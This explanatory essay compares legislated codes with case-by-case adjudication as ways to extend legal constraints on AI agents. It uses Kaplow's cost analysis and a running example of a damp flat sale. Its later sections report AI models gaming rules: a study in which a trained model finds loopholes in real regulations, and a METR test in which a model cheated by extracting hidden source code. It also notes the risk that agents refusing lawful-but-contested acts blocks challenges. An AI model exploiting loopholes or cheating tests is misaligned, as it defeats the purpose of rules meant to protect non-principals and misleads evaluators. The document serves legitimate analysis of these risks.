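# Case-by-case adjudication or codified rules: how constraints on AI agents could develop

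## What are the two ways to extend constraints on AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by bargaining, buying or filing claims. The person it acts for is its principal, the term lawyers and economists use for anyone who delegates a task. Anyone else the agent's actions affect is a non-principal, such as the other side in a sale, a rival bidder or a neighbour. A constraint limits what an agent may do for its principal, in order to protect non-principals.

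No list of constraints will be complete, because agents will do things that its writers did not foresee. Legal systems have two old methods for extending norms to unforeseen conduct. A legislature can write general provisions in advance and amend them when gaps appear, or judges can decide disputes one at a time, after the event, and treat each decision as binding in later disputes of the same kind. The common law, which began in England and spread to the United States and much of the former British Empire, grew largely by the second method. Either method, or a mixture of the two, could in principle govern AI agents.

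### The hypothetical order and the present one

Suppose everyone has a highly capable agent. Agents negotiate rents, contest fines, bid for concert tickets and settle boundary disputes, mostly with other agents. When people bargain for themselves, scruples, fatigue and embarrassment help restrain them. A loyal agent pursues its principal's interests as far as it can, so the constraints have to provide much of that restraint.

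*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) illustrates how open-ended the work could be with an instruction that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman once proposed as a test: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether there are unstated limits on its conduct, and whether it may pass part of the work to other agents. A legislature that tried to list every harmful way of making the million would surely miss some.

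No such order exists, so claims about how it would work have not been tested directly. They rest on legal theory, the history of human legal systems or experiments with current AI models.

Parts of it are in place, though. In January 2025 the AI company OpenAI released Operator, an agent that orders groceries and books flights through a web browser, and competitors have built their own agents. Ordinary law already applies to such agents, but only through people and companies. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that regulation generally imposes requirements on those who produce, distribute and use AI systems, and that the systems do not yet bear legal duties. A buyer deceived by an agent must therefore find a person or company to sue, and Kolt considers who should be liable one of the pressing questions.

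In 2025 *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, went further and proposed placing legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them legal rights. A law-following agent would be loyal to its principal but refuse to break the law on the principal's behalf. An "AI henchman", by contrast, would obey the law only when breaking it would leave the principal worse off. The authors argue most strongly for imposing these duties on agents that do government work, and are unsure how much the law should demand of agents in private dealings.

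The proposal for law-following AI agents does not settle how the body of law they follow should grow. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that a first, imperfect policy would prevent the worst outcomes and give society time to fix the remaining problems through "the normal judicial and legislative means". These two methods, case-by-case adjudication by courts and codified rules from legislatures, may produce quite different constraints.

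### Codes, precedents, rules and standards

A code is a set of general provisions that a legislature or similar body enacts in advance and changes by amendment. It does not mean software here. Earlier writers on law-abiding machines tended to assume that someone would have to translate each law into a computer program. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that AI systems can now reason about ordinary legal prose with some reliability. If they are right, a constraint on an agent can be a plain sentence or even a collection of court judgments.

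A loophole is conduct that complies with the words of a norm but defeats its purpose. A legislature's amendment to close one known loophole is a patch.

Adjudication means deciding a particular dispute after the act, with reasons. The adjudicator may be a court, a private arbiter or, in the hypothetical order, an AI system. A past decision is a precedent if later adjudicators must follow it in sufficiently similar cases. An adjudicator can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. An adjudicator with enough authority can also overrule it, which means declaring that it no longer binds. Whether a precedent applies depends on what makes two cases sufficiently similar, and lawyers have never reduced that to a formula.

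Norms also differ in form. A rule is a norm whose content is fixed before the act, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard is a norm whose content an adjudicator largely settles after the act, such as "drive with reasonable care". A driver doing 60 has broken the speed limit before any judge considers the case, but nobody knows for certain whether driving at 45 in fog was careless until a judge decides.

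Whether a norm belongs to a code or to case law depends on who makes it and when, not on whether it takes the form of a rule or a standard. Codes and case law each contain both.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A legislature makes it, before the act** | A statutory speed limit | The duty of reasonable care towards visitors under the English Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 |
| **An adjudicator makes it, in deciding a dispute** | The US Supreme Court's 48-hour limit for judicial review of an arrest without a warrant | The general duty in the common law of negligence to take reasonable care not to injure others |

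The 48-hour limit shows how a court can turn a standard into a rule without a legislature. In 1975, in *Gerstein v. Pugh*, the US Supreme Court required a "prompt" decision by a judge on whether the police had good grounds for such an arrest. "Prompt" is a standard, and lower courts disagreed about what it required. In 1991, in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin*, the Court set the limit at 48 hours, after which the government has to show an emergency or another extraordinary circumstance.

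Movement in the other direction is just as common. In the US Federal Trade Commission Act, Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in advance, but that phrase gives little guidance about any particular sales pitch. O'Keefe and colleagues note that officials enforce the ban largely after the conduct has occurred, through civil proceedings. A legislature that enacts a standard leaves much of the work of deciding what it prohibits to whoever applies it.

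Whether a ruling comes before or after an act depends on whose act it is. It comes after the act of the parties in the case, but anyone who acts later can read it beforehand, much as they would read a statute.

How precise a rule is and who writes it are separate questions, and evidence about one may not answer the other. If taxpayers find their way around a precise provision, that is evidence against precise provisions. It doesn't yet show whether legislatures or adjudicators write better rules, because an equally precise test from a court would invite the same avoidance.

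### The flat sale

Suppose a seller's AI agent is marketing a ground-floor flat with a damp rear wall. A contractor treated the wall in 2022 and guaranteed the work for ten years, but the damp came back last winter, and the agent has photographs of it. The agent's only constraint is that "an agent must not state a material falsehood to a non-principal". A falsehood is material if it would matter to the hearer's decision.

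The buyer's agent asks about damp. The seller's agent answers that a specialist firm treated the rear wall in 2022 and that the work carries a ten-year guarantee. It offers viewings only during a dry spell in August, when the wall looks sound, and mentions that the owner repainted in June. All of this is true. The buyer's agent is also capable, but it has no access to the photographs, and the answer seems to settle the question. The buyer skips a damp survey and signs, and the paint blisters in November.

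Many human legal systems would already treat that answer as a misrepresentation, because a half-truth can mislead just as a lie can. The example sets that law aside so that interpretation starts from the constraint's wording alone.

A legislature that hears of such sales can add a clause on half-truths, such as "nor may an agent make a true statement that leaves out a fact in its records, if the omission would give a reasonable listener a materially false belief". The clause would apply to every agent from the day it takes effect, including agents that sell cars or insurance rather than flats. It would not help this buyer, because legislatures ordinarily change the law only for the future.

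The drafters also have to settle details in general terms, with no particular dispute in front of them. They use "in its records" instead of the more natural "knows" because O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question how to decide whether an AI agent has broken a norm that depends on a state of mind. The drafters also have to decide when the clause applies. It covers the answer about the guarantee but not the August viewings, because arranging a viewing is not a statement.

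Adjudication starts from the buyer's complaint. The adjudicator looks at the buyer's question, the agent's answer and what the agent had on file, and holds that the agent misled the buyer. Because the buyer had asked about damp, the agent's answer about treatment and a guarantee conveyed that the wall was dry. That was a material falsehood, whatever each sentence asserted on its own. The same decision can supply a remedy. In US contract law, a party can undo a contract if they agreed to it because of a fraudulent or material misrepresentation and were justified in relying on it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar way out for people whom an AI henchman draws into a bad bargain. The seller can object, with some justice, that the wording of the constraint seemed to permit the answer when the agent gave it.

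The next dispute is over the sale of a car. When the buyer asks about accidents, the seller's agent describes one collision in full and leaves out a second. If the adjudicator finds this similar enough to the flat sale, the buyer wins. In the dispute after that, the buyer asked nothing and the agent volunteered nothing. The adjudicator may treat this case differently from the flat sale because there was no answer to mislead anyone. After a few dozen such decisions, there is a norm about half-truths that nobody drafted as a whole, and its limits depend on which disputes happened to arise.

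Both responses, as described here, lean towards standards, because "a reasonable listener" and "misled" leave much to be decided later. The legislature could instead have enacted a precise rule requiring a seller's agent to hand over every record of damp from the past ten years. The adjudicator could have announced an equally precise test, such as requiring an agent that answers a question about a defect to give the date the defect last appeared.

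### What the choice turns on

The most familiar consideration is how much effort each approach takes. Drafting a rule takes effort once, while judging case by case takes effort in every dispute, so the case for rules is stronger when similar conduct recurs often. This might happen if agents copy one another's successful tactics.

Resistance to loopholes probably matters more for constraints on AI agents than for most rules that govern people. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems might learn to comply with the formal wording of legal rules while violating their purpose, and the flat sale is a mild example. Agents may be better at searching for loopholes than the people who write the constraints. It is not obvious whether a detailed clause, a broad standard or a line of cases would best withstand that search.

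Some clauses and some rulings will be mistakes, which raises the questions of how people will discover them, how long they will take to correct, and who bears the loss in the meantime. Case law depends especially on good judgment, because an adjudicator who misreads the flat sale may also decide the outcome for the car buyer, whom nobody in the first dispute has heard of.

Kolt and colleagues observe that existing laws did not generally anticipate the small decisions of billions of AI agents. Human courts could hardly hear all the resulting disputes, but AI adjudicators perhaps could. If their decisions bound later cases, AI adjudicators would set precedent faster than people could read it, which we can call machine-speed precedent.

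The remaining issue is authority, which a legislature can claim from the voters who elected it and a judge from a lawful appointment and published reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues are uneasy about giving even human judges this role, because a single US district judge's reading of the law, idiosyncrasies included, could change the conduct of every law-following agent. They suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. The problem is greater when the judges are AI systems. Kolt and colleagues describe a circular process in which AI systems shape the law that governs AI systems, and so in effect write their own law without legitimate authority.

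## When is it cheaper to write a rule in advance than to judge afterwards?

A rule is worth drafting only if it governs enough acts. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) worked out what that depends on. Ehrlich and Posner (1974) had already made several of the same points about legal costs and behaviour in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, as Kaplow (1997) acknowledges in *General Characteristics of Rules*. This work is economic theory that identifies which costs matter but doesn't measure them, and it predates AI agents by decades.

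### Kaplow's comparison

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards only by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. His example is a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. A rule lists the banned substances in advance, while a standard bans releasing anything "hazardous" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

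Under both the rule and the standard, someone has to find out which chemicals are dangerous. A regulator writing the rule pays for the toxicology at the start, including tests on some chemicals that no factory will ever release. Under the standard, nobody pays until there is a dispute, but the parties and the court may then pay for much the same toxicology in one dispute after another.

A factory manager with a list can look the chemical up. Without one, she has to predict what a court would conclude, perhaps with help from a chemist and a lawyer, and she will pay for advice only if it might change her decision. Kaplow's 1997 entry describes what happens when this advice is expensive. Managers with little to gain from the discharge give it up, even if it would have been harmless, while those with a great deal to gain go ahead and risk the penalty. Only those in between pay for advice. Besides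 the advisers' fees, the lack of a list therefore leads some managers to give up harmless discharges and others to make harmful ones.

Kaplow thinks rules can be subtler than standards. Tax codes and many safety regulations draw much finer distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what tax or what precautions were appropriate. A standard allows an adjudicator to consider everything relevant but doesn't provide the time or money to do so, and nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes.

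### How many acts a rule needs

The argument can be put in one line, although the notation here is a reconstruction and not Kaplow's own. The total cost of a norm is

D + n(L + qA + E)

where

- D is the cost of fixing the norm's content in advance
- n is the number of acts the norm governs
- L is the cost, per act, of learning what the norm requires
- q is the share of acts that end in adjudication
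- A is the cost of one adjudication
- E is the expected loss per act from bad fit, meaning harmful acts that go ahead and harmless ones that don't.

To compare a rule with a standard, let d be the extra cost of writing the rule. Let l be what the rule saves per act in learning, a what it saves per adjudication, and e the extra loss per act because it fits worse. Subtracting the standard's total from the rule's leaves d − n(l + qa − e). The rule is cheaper when this is negative, so it breaks even at

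n = d / (l + qa − e)

provided that l + qa is larger than e. If it isn't, the rule never breaks even, however many people act under it.

In the flat sale, a legislature could either require a seller's agent to hand over every record of damp from the past ten years or forbid it to mislead buyers about damp. Suppose the records rule costs 1,000,000 more to write, in whatever currency. It saves 2 per sale because nobody needs advice on what counts as misleading. One sale in a thousand reaches an adjudicator, who only has to check whether the agent sent the records. That saves 5,000 per case, or 5 per sale. But the rule also costs 4 more per sale because it doesn't suit every sale. Buyers have to read reports on a leak that a plumber fixed eight years ago, and a seller who never kept records has nothing to hand over.

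The rule saves a net 2 + 5 − 4 = 3 per sale, so it breaks even at about 333,000 sales. It is 700,000 behind after 100,000 sales and 2,000,000 ahead after a million. These figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to the loss from bad fit. If that loss is 6 instead of 4, the rule breaks even at a million sales, and at 7 it never does.

The calculation favours settling a norm's content early, whether a legislature or a court does it. Kaplow classes a norm as rule-like whenever people know in advance what will decide their case. If everyone expects courts to rely on a recent government study of toxic chemicals, the effect is almost the same as if the legislature had enacted the study's results as a list. A clear precedent could also tell people in advance what will decide their case. Suppose the first fifty rulings on damp produce a test as clear and as well fitted as the records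 rule. At one dispute per thousand sales, those rulings take 50,000 sales to accumulate, and the legislature's rule would have saved 150,000 over that period. After that, the two cost the same per sale, so the legislature never recovers its extra million. High volume is therefore a weak argument for codes over case law if courts settle the main questions quickly.

### When AI makes judgment cheap

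A capable agent could read every past ruling on damp and predict, at almost no cost, whether a proposed answer would mislead. An AI adjudicator might decide the remaining disputes for very little. A rule would then save much less. If the saving in learning fell from 2 to 0.01 per sale and the saving in adjudication fell from 5 to 0.005, with everything else unchanged, the rule would save 0.015 per sale and lose 4. That is a net loss of 3.985 on every sale, so a legislature would do better with the standard even if drafting the rule cost nothing.

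High volume therefore no longer favours rules. In the older calculation, a million sales were a reason to write a rule in advance, but here they multiply the harm done by a rule that fits badly.

This assumes that agents predict adjudicators well and continue to dispute only one sale in a thousand. If filing a claim became so cheap that agents disputed every sale, the rule would again save 5 per sale on adjudication.

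Defenders of rules have a good reply, that AI can draft as well as judge. It could help a legislature write a much more detailed rule about damp that distinguishes a leak fixed long ago from damp that keeps returning and specifies what sellers without records must do. Cheaper drafting alone would not be enough, since even the rule that cost nothing to write did worse than the standard. The extra detail also has to remove nearly all of the bad fit. If the detailed rule costs only 1,000 more than the standard and loses only 0.005 per sale through bad fit, it saves 0.01 per sale overall and breaks even at 100,000 sales.

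| Illustrative case | Extra drafting cost | Saved per act in learning | Saved per act in adjudication | Lost per act through bad fit | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learn and judge | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5 | 4 | About 333,000 acts |
| AI learns and judges | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4 | Never |
| AI also drafts a detailed rule | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 100,000 acts |

Kaplow's own account of precision supports this reply. Detailed rules burden people largely because people have to learn them. If a regulator sets out complicated routes for hazardous cargo, most drivers will ignore the scheme, and only firms that regularly carry such cargo will study it. An AI agent could consult the whole scheme before every journey. Kaplow argues that finer distinctions become more worthwhile as information gets easier to obtain, especially where some acts do much more harm than others.

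Once AI makes both drafting rules and judging cases cheap, the choice between them depends mostly on how well each fits the conduct it governs. A detailed rule can fit very well when its drafters foresaw the case. When nobody foresaw the conduct, cheap drafting helps only if the legislature amends the rule quickly, whereas a standard lets the adjudicator consider the new facts at once.

### An instruction for every situation

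Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, took the idea of cheap detail much further. They predicted that lawmakers would enact broad goals and that machines would translate these into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", which they call microdirectives. A person facing a legal choice would receive the command for her situation before acting. Casey and Niblett claim that microdirectives would provide the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either, and that lawmakers would no longer need to choose between them.

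Their best-known illustration, which Eliot (2020) quotes at length in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, is about driving. A legislature states that it wants the best combination of safety and travel time. On a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m., a driver with twelve years' experience sees a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on her dashboard. The limit changes with the conditions without any change to the statute.

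In the flat sale, the seller's agent would submit the buyer's question and its own records to the machine before answering. The machine might reply, "send last winter's photographs before you mention the guarantee". The agent would learn what the law requires with almost no effort, and an adjudicator would only have to check whether it had followed the instruction. If the machine has interpreted the aim correctly, the instruction should also fit the case very well. Most of the cost would come from building and testing the machine.

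Some laws already update themselves in a modest way. Eliot quotes McGinnis and Wasick, who write about what they call dynamic rules. Their example is the US Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, which tied tax brackets to inflation. During the 1970s, inflation had kept pushing Americans into higher brackets although their purchasing power had not risen, and Congress had to keep revising the brackets. Congress chose the Act's formula, and anyone with the published price figures can check the result. But the driver can't check the figure of 51.2 this way, because she would need to know how the machine weighed her experience against the rain.

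Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie develop a larger version of the idea in their 2023 book *The Legal Singularity*. They look forward to "functional completeness", when practically any legal question will have an immediate and just answer. Their moral argument is that legal uncertainty favours the wealthy, who can pay for advice and exploit ambiguity. To support the project's feasibility, they cite their own models of the economic substance doctrine in US tax law, under which courts disregard transactions with no real purpose apart from saving tax. According to Markou's *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026), these models predict outcomes with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

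That result suggests that even a broad standard can be fairly predictable, but it gives little reason to replace the standard with a catalogue of commands. If a machine can tell taxpayers how a court would probably rule, they already have much of the advance guidance that a rule would give. On Kaplow's definition, the standard has then become more rule-like without any change in its wording. The accuracy figure also comes from a single area of law with a body of past decisions to learn from, so it is weak evidence of how well a machine could predict rulings on conduct that no court has yet considered.

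Markou takes this last point further. In earlier work, he and Simon Deakin distinguished between correcting errors by reviewing past decisions, as appeal courts do, and stretching legal language to cover new kinds of facts, sometimes by breaking with precedent. They argue that machine learning can model the first kind of legal reasoning but not the second. Markou also cites Reuben Binns's observation that a new precedent can overrule an old one, whereas in machine learning a new data point is only added to the existing data and may not change how similar cases are treated.

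Binns's observation fits a model that learns statistically from thousands of outcomes. It applies less to a current language model, because an operator can give the model the new ruling before the next case. The model may not apply the ruling properly, but the ruling can affect its decision without first having to outweigh the old ones in its training data.

### Who sets the aim, and who can object?

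Safety and travel time conflict, so before a machine can choose a speed of 51.2 over 48 or 55, someone has to decide how much extra risk of injury is worth accepting to save an hour of driving. If the legislature doesn't decide, the people who build the machine will have to. Casey and Niblett expect human lawmakers to go on setting the broad objectives, but a broad objective is itself a kind of standard, and much of the law's content lies in the trade-offs it leaves open.

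The same difficulty arises with the flat. Suppose the aim is to keep agents from misleading buyers and sales from dragging on. Sellers bear most of the losses from delay, and buyers bear most of the losses from hidden damp. The formula adds these losses together regardless of who bears them, so an instruction could minimise the total while leaving most of it with non-principals, the people the constraint is meant to protect.

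Markou argues that automation moves discretion from judges, who exercise it openly in particular cases, to whoever chooses what the system measures, what data it learns from, where its thresholds lie and how it handles exceptions. One of his examples is Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Its computer system spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayment if the average suggested that she had received too much. Many claimants had irregular work, so the average could be badly wrong for the fortnights when they received benefits. A choice about data processing had in effect changed who owed money. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was invalid. Robodebt is evidence of how a technical choice can hide a legal decision, and of why somebody must be able to challenge that decision.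 It is poorer evidence about how accurate microdirectives would be, because its formula was far cruder than anything Casey and Niblett had in mind.

Aidid and Alarie reply to such critics that defenders of slow, open-ended legal reasoning are protecting the craft of an elite while litigants wait, and that existing courts misclassify cases in ways that harm women and people of colour most. They say a computer works with the same materials as a judge, namely established rules and facts. Markou accepts that present legal systems are slow, costly and unequal, but objects that ordinary people have even less access to government procurement, software vendors and the management of models than they have to courts. He adds that time, published reasons and room for argument help make law accountable, and concludes that a system without them would no longer be law.

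One can take the worry about accountability seriously without accepting that conclusion. A legislature could require reasons for every microdirective and give people a right of appeal. But somebody would then have to hear the appeals, decide whether the machine had interpreted the legislature's aim correctly, and say what follows for similar cases, so microdirectives would still need adjudication and probably precedent.

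AI agents make norms harder to challenge in another way. In a passage Eliot quotes, Casey and Niblett describe a "dystopian" variant in which lawmakers turn microdirectives into physical restraints. Instead of telling a doctor that an operation would be negligent, the system switches off the equipment. An agent that refuses unlawful instructions comes close to this, at least for a principal who has no other practical way to act. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records "perfect enforcement" among the risks discussed at the workshop, which brought together more than forty scholars. A person who thinks a norm is mistaken can sometimes break it and defend herself in court. If her agent refuses to act, there is no act to defend, and the dispute that might have corrected the norm never begins. She would need some way to challenge the norm beforehand.

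### When agents change the fit

Each calculation above used a fixed number for the loss from bad fit. That is reasonable if people mostly find the gaps in a norm by accident, but much less so if capable agents search for them.

Under the records rule, for example, a seller's agent could ask its surveyor to report by telephone so that no record of damp exists, or send the buyer 4,000 pages an hour before the deadline. Suppose that after 200,000 sales agents discover and copy such tactics, raising the loss from bad fit from 4 to 8 per sale. By then the rule has recovered 600,000 of its extra drafting cost, but from then on it costs 1 more per sale than the standard, so it never recovers the other 400,000. The legislature can amend the rule, but it has to pay for the drafting, and agents may then find other tactics.

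Kaplow was aware of this problem in human law. In his 1997 entry, he mentions taxpayers who devise complicated schemes to get round simple commands, and suggests that a more complex law might cost less overall if it discouraged such schemes. He also notes that people may spend too much on learning the law when the knowledge helps them escape its penalties. In the formula, making the law easier to learn only reduced costs, but it also helps an agent that is looking for a loophole to find one.

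The loss under a standard can also rise if agents learn which misleading answers an adjudicator tends to excuse. The rule becomes the worse choice in this example only because the standard's loss was assumed to stay the same.

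## How well do written rules survive agents that search for loopholes?

The records rule for flats was no longer worth having once sellers' agents found ways round it. How soon that happens to a rule depends partly on how it is drafted, but also on how many agents are looking for loopholes.

### Why drafters leave gaps

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard explanation of why written rules have unclear cases in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers a family car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words their open texture. He argued that it arises because drafters can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. In this example, nobody has had to weigh the quiet of the park against the children's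 pleasure until the toy car turns up.

Open texture explains disputes about what a word covers, but a rule can have a loophole even when its words are clear. A more precise definition of "falsehood" would not have helped the buyer in the flat sale, because everything the agent told them was true by any definition.

Many gaps in human law go unused because looking for them is expensive. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that specialist tax lawyers in the United States often charge more than $1,000 an hour. Reconstructing and verifying each tax strategy in the study took at least nine hours of expert time, even though all the strategies were already publicly known. Nobody would pay that much to get round a rule about damp in a single flat, but every seller's AI agent could try for very little money.

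### What many searches find

Suppose a single search has a probability p of finding a particular gap. If n searches are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each search has a probability p = 0.001 of finding a gap in a rule, a hundred searches will find it 9.5 per cent of the time, a thousand will find it 63 per cent of the time, and ten thousand will almost always find it. A drafter who tries thirty ways round a clause and finds nothing has learned little, because thirty searches would miss such a gap 97 per cent of the time.

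Agents that run on the same model tend to miss the same gaps, so their searches aren't independent. Suppose the model can detect only one gap in ten, and each search has a 1 per cent chance of finding a given gap of that kind. The average chance per search is still 0.001, but ten thousand searches now find a given gap only about 10 per cent of the time, because the model can't detect the other nine in ten however often it searches. Those gaps stay hidden until somebody searches with a different model.

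On the other hand, a gap that the model is able to find will turn up in about a hundred of those ten thousand searches, so many agents may start using it at around the same time. If agents can pass on tactics that work, a single discovery is enough, because the agents that receive it don't have to search.

### An experiment with real regulations

The most direct evidence that AI models find such gaps comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments. Each contains a regulation in ordinary prose, a role such as a traveller buying airline tickets, and a scoring scheme that gives points for what a person in that role would want.

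Thirty-two of the environments come from real regulations with loopholes that people found and institutions later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key. They used a language model to draft another 20 environments around planted loopholes, and human annotators refined the drafts. The last 20 retell those planted cases as fiction, in settings such as a magical academy, so that remembering real law would help little.

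The main model in the experiment was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model whose parameters anyone can download. Its prompt contained the regulation, the scoring scheme, any patches so far and a request for a high-scoring strategy, but no instruction to look for loopholes. It wrote six plans in each round. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out their consequences under hidden dynamics that stayed the same throughout, and added up the points.

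Liu and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. A plan earned nothing if it broke a patch. Otherwise it earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the plans in that round. After each round, the system wrote a patch against each successful loophole and added it to the next prompt. A standard run had ten rounds, for a total of 60 plans per environment.

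For 61.25 per cent of the historical fixes to the real regulations, at least one of the trained model's plans exploited the weakness that the fix had closed. Of the strategies it found, 90.85 per cent matched a historical fix. Liu and colleagues compared these results with three methods that used the same number of plans without training the model.

| Method | Historical fixes matched | Strategies matching a historical fix | Planted loopholes matched, realistic settings | Planted loopholes matched, fictional settings |
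|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans at once, no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but it beat asking the untrained model for all the plans at once by only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional settings, the untrained model did better. The model apparently had most of the ability before training. This is worse news for drafters than the headline result, because an ordinary agent told to do well might find many of the same gaps.

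Some of the success on real regulations could come from memory, since people had written about these loopholes for years. Memory is unlikely to explain the results on fictional regulations, where every method matched at least half of the planted loopholes.

One of the environments reproduces the US rules, set by a 1984 Act, on when cheaper generic drugs may compete with patented ones. The training run's first patch corresponded to a fix that Congress enacted in 2003, 19 years after the Act. Later patches corresponded to a 2013 US Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. Actavis*, which came 29 years after the Act, and then to bills that Congress has debated but not passed.

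### Penalties, patches and self-restraint

Liu and colleagues tested whether harsher penalties for bad outcomes would prevent loopholes. They multiplied the deductions in the scoring scheme, such as the points lost when a platform suspends an account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the normal level the model found most of the historical ones, perhaps because a good loophole avoids whatever triggers the penalty.

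They also tried changing the training itself in three of the environments. Without these changes, the model matched 70 per cent of the historical fixes. The most effective change, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced this only to 57 per cent.

Patching had a larger effect, but it didn't end the search for loopholes. When Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, the model kept finding new loopholes throughout. The total ranged from 12 distinct loopholes in the rules on basketball teams' salaries to 65 in the conditions of carriage for airline tickets. Later plans often scored lower but used the same mechanism as earlier ones, in a form that followed the wording of the patches more closely. Liu and colleagues attributed this to patches that addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

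The clause on half-truths in the flat sale could be evaded in the same way. Because it applies to facts in the agent's records, the seller could give the photographs of the damp to a second agent that handles repairs. If the legislature then extended the clause to the records of every agent with the same principal, the seller could ask the contractor to keep the photographs until after the sale. Each amendment covers the previous evasion, but the seller can still arrange for the selling agent not to hold what the buyer needs to know.

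The long runs can also be read more hopefully. In three of the five environments, the best score came within about the first dozen rounds, so the early patches seem to have removed the most profitable exploits. By the last round, the pass rate was zero in four environments and 17 per cent in the fifth. These figures are weak evidence because a single round contains only a few plans. They also don't measure how much honest conduct the accumulated patches, as many as 58 in one environment, would have blocked.

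Liu and colleagues found that the trained model could not reliably police itself. When asked whether its own strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes on average. It did better when the exploit had an explicit legal or ethical label, and worse with procedural ambiguities and gaps between institutions. Models often refused when bluntly asked to hack the system, but almost never when asked to maximise the score, even if the resulting plan used a loophole. The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would have the same difficulty, because an agent can refuse to use a loophole only if it recognises it.

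### How much the experiment can support

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real-world damage. They used a simulator to determine whether each plan worked, and a real airline or drug regulator might have reacted differently. They also used a language model to determine whether a plan matched a historical fix. The model's labels matched human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, although the two people who first labelled those pairs agreed with each other on only 83. Four other open-weight models, all small, matched between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical fixes. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models.

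The legislature in the experiment had the advantage of patching its rules after every round of six plans, which is faster than any real parliament amends its laws. But a language model wrote the patches in response to particular exploits, and a good drafter with time to think might have addressed the mechanism behind them.

The experiment's largest omission is a court that could rule that a plan defeated the purpose of the regulation. A plan succeeded if it complied with the wording of the patches and scored well, so the results are about norms enforced only by their wording. Many legal systems also have broad anti-avoidance standards, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the 65 airline loopholes would have held up before a judge who could apply one.

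### Evidence from stronger models and from tax

The stronger commercial models have shown a related tendency in tests of software skills. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

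| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

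The comparison between the first and last rows matters most for constraints on agents. An adjudicator that checked only whether the final answer was right would have credited the model with a time horizon more than twenty times as long as the one it would have received from an adjudicator that also checked how the model got there. But this is indirect evidence about loopholes. Some of the cheating broke an explicit prohibition, and METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often cheating occurs. A weakness in a software test also doesn't closely resemble a gap in a statute.

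Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested models on actual law, using 36 known US strategies for reducing tax. Most came from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions, and two came from flaws in the wording of Congress's 2017 tax bill. For each strategy, they gave a model the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked it to devise the steps. A tax expert judged 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview workable, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One workable answer, which appears to be new, split a pair of offsetting investments so that the taxpayer received most of the loss and other people most of the gain.

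Those two models date from 2024, so the success rates probably understate what current models can do. However, the prompts made the task much easier by including the legal texts on which a known strategy relied. An agent given the whole tax code would first have to find the relevant provisions.

Newer models had trouble recognising strategies that could not work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each known strategy so that it would fail, then asked models from 2025 whether the altered version was at least arguable. Claude 4 accepted 20 of the 36 broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and o3 accepted 12. An agent with that weakness would propose many unworkable strategies to its principal along with the good ones.

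A legally unsound loophole can still harm non-principals if it is plausible enough to use and unlikely enough to reach an adjudicator. In US tax law, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy may avoid penalties if it had a reasonable basis, even if a court would reject it. Many taxpayers use arguable strategies hoping that nobody will examine them.

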